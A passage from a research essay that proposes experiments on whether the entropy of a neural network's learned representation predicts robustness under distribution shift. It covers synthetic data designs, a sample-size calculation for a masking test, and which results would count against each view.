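Harun and colleagues came closest to this design with their ten-class networks. As they strengthened the entropy term, effective rank rose from 2,212 to 4,815 and transfer improved. In-distribution accuracy fell, which alone would have predicted worse transfer. But they tested only new tasks, with new classifiers, and never lowered entropy below its ordinary level.

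Researchers should also report results for every value of β they try, or set a rule for choosing β without using shifted data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argued that a method without such a rule is incomplete. In its comparison across seven datasets, carefully tuned ordinary training performed as well as the best specialised methods.

### Synthetic data with independent entropies

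Synthetic data let experimenters set the entropy of the invariant and spurious features separately, which they can't do with natural images. Suppose the label is a fair coin flip and each feature has a sign and a size. In training, each feature's sign matches the label 90% of the time, with independent errors. The size is drawn at random, independently of the label. A feature with one possible size has 1 bit of entropy, and a feature with eight equally likely sizes has 4 bits. After the shift, the spurious sign matches the label only 10% of the time.

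The table shows what happens if an encoder passes on whole features and the classifier guesses when two signs disagree.

| Z keeps | Training accuracy | Accuracy after the shift | H(Z), spurious feature has eight sizes | H(Z), invariant feature has eight sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 90% | 90% | 1 bit | 4 bits |
| Spurious feature | 90% | 10% | 4 bits | 1 bit |
| Both | 90% | 50% | 4.68 bits | 4.68 bits |

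Training accuracy is the same in every row, so it can't explain any difference in robustness. The representation with the lowest entropy is the most robust in the first version of the data and the least robust in the second. A real network can drop the sizes and keep only the signs, so the question is what trained networks do. If an entropy penalty helps in the first version and hurts in the second, its effect depends on which feature happens to be simpler. If it helps in both, networks must tend to keep the invariant feature when they compress.

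The design should also vary how easily the network can learn each feature. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, 2020) identified two reasons why networks rely on spurious features even in easy tasks, one geometric and one statistical, and built experiments to isolate each. An effect of entropy would be more convincing if it remained when both were held fixed.

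A variant could test the claim about rare features. One feature is on in 1% of 50,000 images and looks different in each of those 500. Another is on in half of the images but has only 500 different appearances, each repeated 50 times. Their entropies are 0.08 and 1 bits, but the training set contains 500 distinct examples of each. If the network recognises new appearances of both equally well, recognition depends on the number of distinct examples, and entropy is only a rough guide to that number.

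### How many models the masking test needs

The unit of analysis should be the trained model, however many masks one tests on it. For each model, one subtracts the average accuracy under the matched random masks from the accuracy under the lowest-entropy mask. The number of models needed to detect a mean difference δ is about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² σ² / δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of these differences across models, z₁ depends on the significance level and z₂ on the power, the chance of detecting a real difference.

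Schoots and Cope do not report σ, but their separate standard deviations for the two masks give a rough value. On Plant Village with three candidates, these are 5.5 and 2.5 points. If the two changes are uncorrelated, σ² = 5.5² + 2.5² = 36.5, so σ is about 6 points. A positive correlation would make it smaller. Suppose that a difference of 2 points is the smallest worth detecting, which is about what they found there. Testing three datasets at an overall level of 5% gives z₁ = 2.39, and a power of 90% gives z₂ = 1.28. Then

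n = (2.39 + 1.28)² × 36.5 / 2² ≈ 123.

Because σ is estimated from the data, a correction raises this to about 126. Since three of their 54 models failed to converge, one should plan for about 135.

Holding task difficulty fixed greatly reduces the number of models needed. The same calculation gives about 3,200 models when it uses the standard deviations across all their models, 23.7 and 19.6 points. Large effects need far fewer models. Detecting the 10-point advantage of the lowest-entropy mask on MNIST with three candidates would take about a dozen.

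The same 126 models could also be used to show that an effect is negligible. Kousar and Zia fixed a margin before their main runs and counted an effect as equivalent to zero if its 90% confidence interval lay entirely inside that margin. If the true difference were zero, this test with a margin of 2 points would find equivalence about 96% of the time on any one dataset.

### Results that would count against each view

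The view that rare features are fragile would be less plausible if the lowest-entropy mask stayed within 2 points of the matched random masks on several shifts that clearly reduce accuracy, or if a gain appeared only with a replacement value of 0.5.

If lowering entropy reduced effective robustness on the original task across several kinds of shift, that would be strong evidence against the view that representations should keep less information. If an entropy penalty helped only when the spurious feature had the higher entropy, compression would be useful for some datasets but not as a general method.

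Those who favour keeping more information in the representation should expect higher entropy to help on new tasks, at least for the narrowly trained encoders. If it did not, even with plenty of labelled examples for the new classifier, their case would be weak. If it helped on new tasks but never on the original task under shift, their view would hold for reusable encoders but not for robustness in the stricter sense.

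No experiment can overturn the examples in which two representations have equal entropy and unequal robustness. But the claim that the amount of information in a representation does not help predict robustness in practice would be wrong if entropy, measured only on training data, predicted effective robustness for architectures and shifts that were not used to fit the relation.
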